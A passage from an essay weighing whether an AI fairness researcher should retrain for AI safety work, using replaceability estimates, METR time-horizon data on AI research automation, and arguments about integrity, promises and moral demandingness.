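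| Input | Main estimate | Range | Gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lost to retraining | 2 | 1 to 3 | +4 to −8 |
| Her yearly output in fairness | 12 | 10 to 14 | +18 to −22 |
| Her successor's yearly output | 7 | 0 to 10 | −72 to +28 |
| Her yearly output in safety | 20 | 15 to 25 | −42 to +38 |
| The other safety candidate's yearly output | 14 | 0 to 18 | +110 to −34 |

Her choice depends most on who would take the safety post if she didn't. She should clearly move if it would otherwise stay empty, and stay if someone almost as good would take it. The two years of retraining hardly change the result, though they probably worry her most.

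Counting the chain of replacements can reverse this result. Suppose that if the researcher takes the safety post, the other candidate finds different safety work worth 9 units a year, and the researcher's successor gives up work worth 3 units a year to replace her. Moving then comes out 40 units ahead, with every figure in the table unchanged.

She might also find a safety job that uses her ten years of experience. Many safety tests don't measure what they are meant to measure, a problem fairness researchers have long dealt with. Suppose that such a job needs only six months of retraining, that she would do 17 units a year in it, and that a typical safety candidate would do 10 because he has never audited a product in use. Moving then gains 9.5 × 7 − 50 = 16.5 units, even though her output is lower than in the first safety job.

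A short project could help her decide. Suppose she is equally likely to do 15 or 25 units a year in safety, and a month-long project would show her which. She can then move only if the figure is 25. That option is worth 19 units on average, and she gives up about 1 unit of fairness work during the month. No month-long project is that reliable, but even a rather unreliable one would be worth the time.

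Learning to train models would make her a better auditor if she came back, so the two years wouldn't be a complete loss. Coming back might still be hard if she had lost touch with her contacts or if the government had cancelled grants in her old field, as happened in the United States in 2025.

### When AI does the research

The example treats a year of her work as equally valuable throughout the decade, which is doubtful now that AI does some research itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take.

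In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about 270 hours in one year and about 2,700 hours in two, more than a year of full-time work. A fairness researcher who spent those two years learning to run standard machine-learning experiments might find that AI could run them for her by the time she finished.

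The trend itself looks solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Systematic errors in the human completion times could throw the horizons off by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress.

The trend's implications for real research are less clear. METR stresses that its tasks are self-contained, with clear measures of success, and that the people it times are more like new hires than experienced staff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI performance on real work would trail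 performance on the tests by only 18 months if both improved at the same rate. Naam argues that performance on real work is improving more slowly, so the gap is growing.

Work that a computer can score will probably be the first to need much less of a researcher's time. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them an older or a newer Anthropic model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

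Much of a hiring audit is this kind of work, and so is reducing a known failure in a chatbot. The graduate would be unwise to build a career on either skill alone.

AI models are taking longer to match people at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) assessed six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

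But someone who chooses AI ethics because machines can't do philosophy may have to reconsider quite soon. METR now rates the newest models' test designs as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year ago. Benjamin Todd, who helped start 80,000 Hours, thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such tasks. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) extends the recent trend and projects that models will match experts at judging conceptual arguments in the first half of 2028.

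Winning the trust of affected people takes more than a researcher's ability. A warehouse worker who fears dismissal may talk to someone her union has known for years but refuse to talk to an AI agent, however good its questions are. A hospital will want a person it can hold responsible for its patients' records. As analysis becomes cheaper, access to people and records will limit more projects, so researchers who already have that access will become more valuable.

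Building that trust takes years, which is a good reason to start early. Some evidence can also be collected only now. Teenagers interviewed in 2030 about the chatbots they used in 2026 won't give the answers they would have given at the time. In safety, the most urgent work may be finding ways to check research that AI produces, because every later result will depend on those checks.

### Whether this favours safety work now

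Some people think anyone who can help with safety should do so immediately. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) takes this as a sign that "we are running out of time". If so, a safety result in 2027 could be worth far more than the same result in 2030.

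Outsiders can't check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but considers runaway progress "far from inevitable". One reason is that AI systems that work around the clock may still run short of computing power for their experiments.

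The same speed can be an argument for leaving safety research to machines. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) says such a system could work on safety too. If so, a person's experiments in 2027 might seem trivial compared with what thousands of copies of the system did a year later. But people would still have to decide whether to believe the results, because it would be reckless to leave that decision to the systems whose safety was in question. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

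Urgency is partly a reason for the fairness researcher not to move into safety work, because retraining would use up much of the time left. If only three useful years are left and she spends two of them retraining, moving loses 9 units on the main estimates (1 × 6 − 3 × 5 = −9). If the safety post would otherwise stay empty, moving still gains 5 units. With 20 years left, moving gains 8 units even if another candidate would take the post. So the sooner someone expects a catastrophe, the keener she should be on safety work she can start next month, and the less keen on a long retraining.

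AI that raises everyone's output by the same proportion doesn't change the sign of any of these results, but AI that narrows the gap between her and the next person can. If AI makes the other safety candidate nearly as good as she is but can't replace her hospital contacts, she should stay.

### Promises, integrity and belonging

The fairness researcher may also have reasons to stay that don't show up in her output. Perhaps she has promised to see three doctoral students through, or told tenants who gave her their rejection letters that she would use them to challenge a landlord's software. These people have a claim on her that strangers don't, even if she could do more for the strangers. Such a claim usually delays a move rather than rules it out. She can finish the tenants' study or find someone they accept to take it over, and she should count that time as part of the years it takes to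 move.

Integrity is harder to quantify. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs a job and could have one developing chemical weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and make faster progress. If we consider only replaceability, it seems George should accept. Many people think it also matters that he would be spending his life on a project he despises.

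*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013) discusses integrity and harm as objections to choosing a career this way. A fairness researcher faces a milder version of George's problem if the safety team at a company she considers reckless offers her a job. Her refusal may change nothing at the company, but it isn't irrational for her to care what she helps to build.

Integrity can also be a reason to leave fairness research for AI safety. Someone who sincerely believes that AI may kill everyone, but stays in fairness research because she has tenure and gets invited to good conferences, isn't being true to her values.

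Belonging to an affected community can give a researcher knowledge that others lack. Joy Buolamwini began studying face analysis after software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. A researcher with lighter skin could have used the same program for years without noticing the problem. An opportunity cost calculation can include some of the value of this knowledge, because it makes her more productive and harder to replace. But people who live with a system may also have a right to help decide what counts as a fair version of it, which an outsider can't exercise for them, even one with more statistical skill.

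It would be unfair to conclude from this that members of such communities have a duty to study their own mistreatment. A Black computer scientist who wants to work on superintelligence has no obligation to work on hiring audits instead. Her background might even be rarer and more useful in safety research, where Silva and Oduro found little attention to Black communities.

### The best agenda or a good one

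Some philosophers, especially utilitarians, think people ought to choose whatever career does the most good overall. On this view, the fairness researcher is doing wrong by staying if moving to safety would do more good. Most people find this too demanding, because it would also mean that nearly every violinist and pastry chef is doing wrong.

A less demanding argument is harder to dismiss. In *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton describes two children about to be crushed by a collapsing building. A passer-by can save one or both, but either rescue would leave him without the use of his arms. It seems permissible to save neither, since the sacrifice is so great. Yet it seems wrong to save only one, when saving the other would require no further sacrifice. Similarly, nobody has to devote her career to reducing the harm from AI, but someone who will do so anyway might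 need a reason to pick the agenda that does much less good.

Horton noticed that if saving one child is wrong and saving neither is permissible, a passer-by who won't save both should seemingly save neither, which can't be right. Critics of AI ethics risk a similar result when they tell a fairness researcher that her work is a waste of time. She may leave for a job in advertising, which would help neither job applicants nor safety researchers.

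The argument also applies only if both options require about the same sacrifice from the researcher. The fairness researcher would have to retrain for two years and leave colleagues she has known for a decade, so she can decline to move without having to show that fairness is the better cause. The graduate can't decline on those grounds, since either career would require about the same sacrifice from her. But the difference between 10 units and 14 is well within the error of any estimate she could make, so she hardly does wrong by choosing the audits on those figures. Her choice would be harder to defend if the safety post would stay empty without her and she had never asked whether it would.
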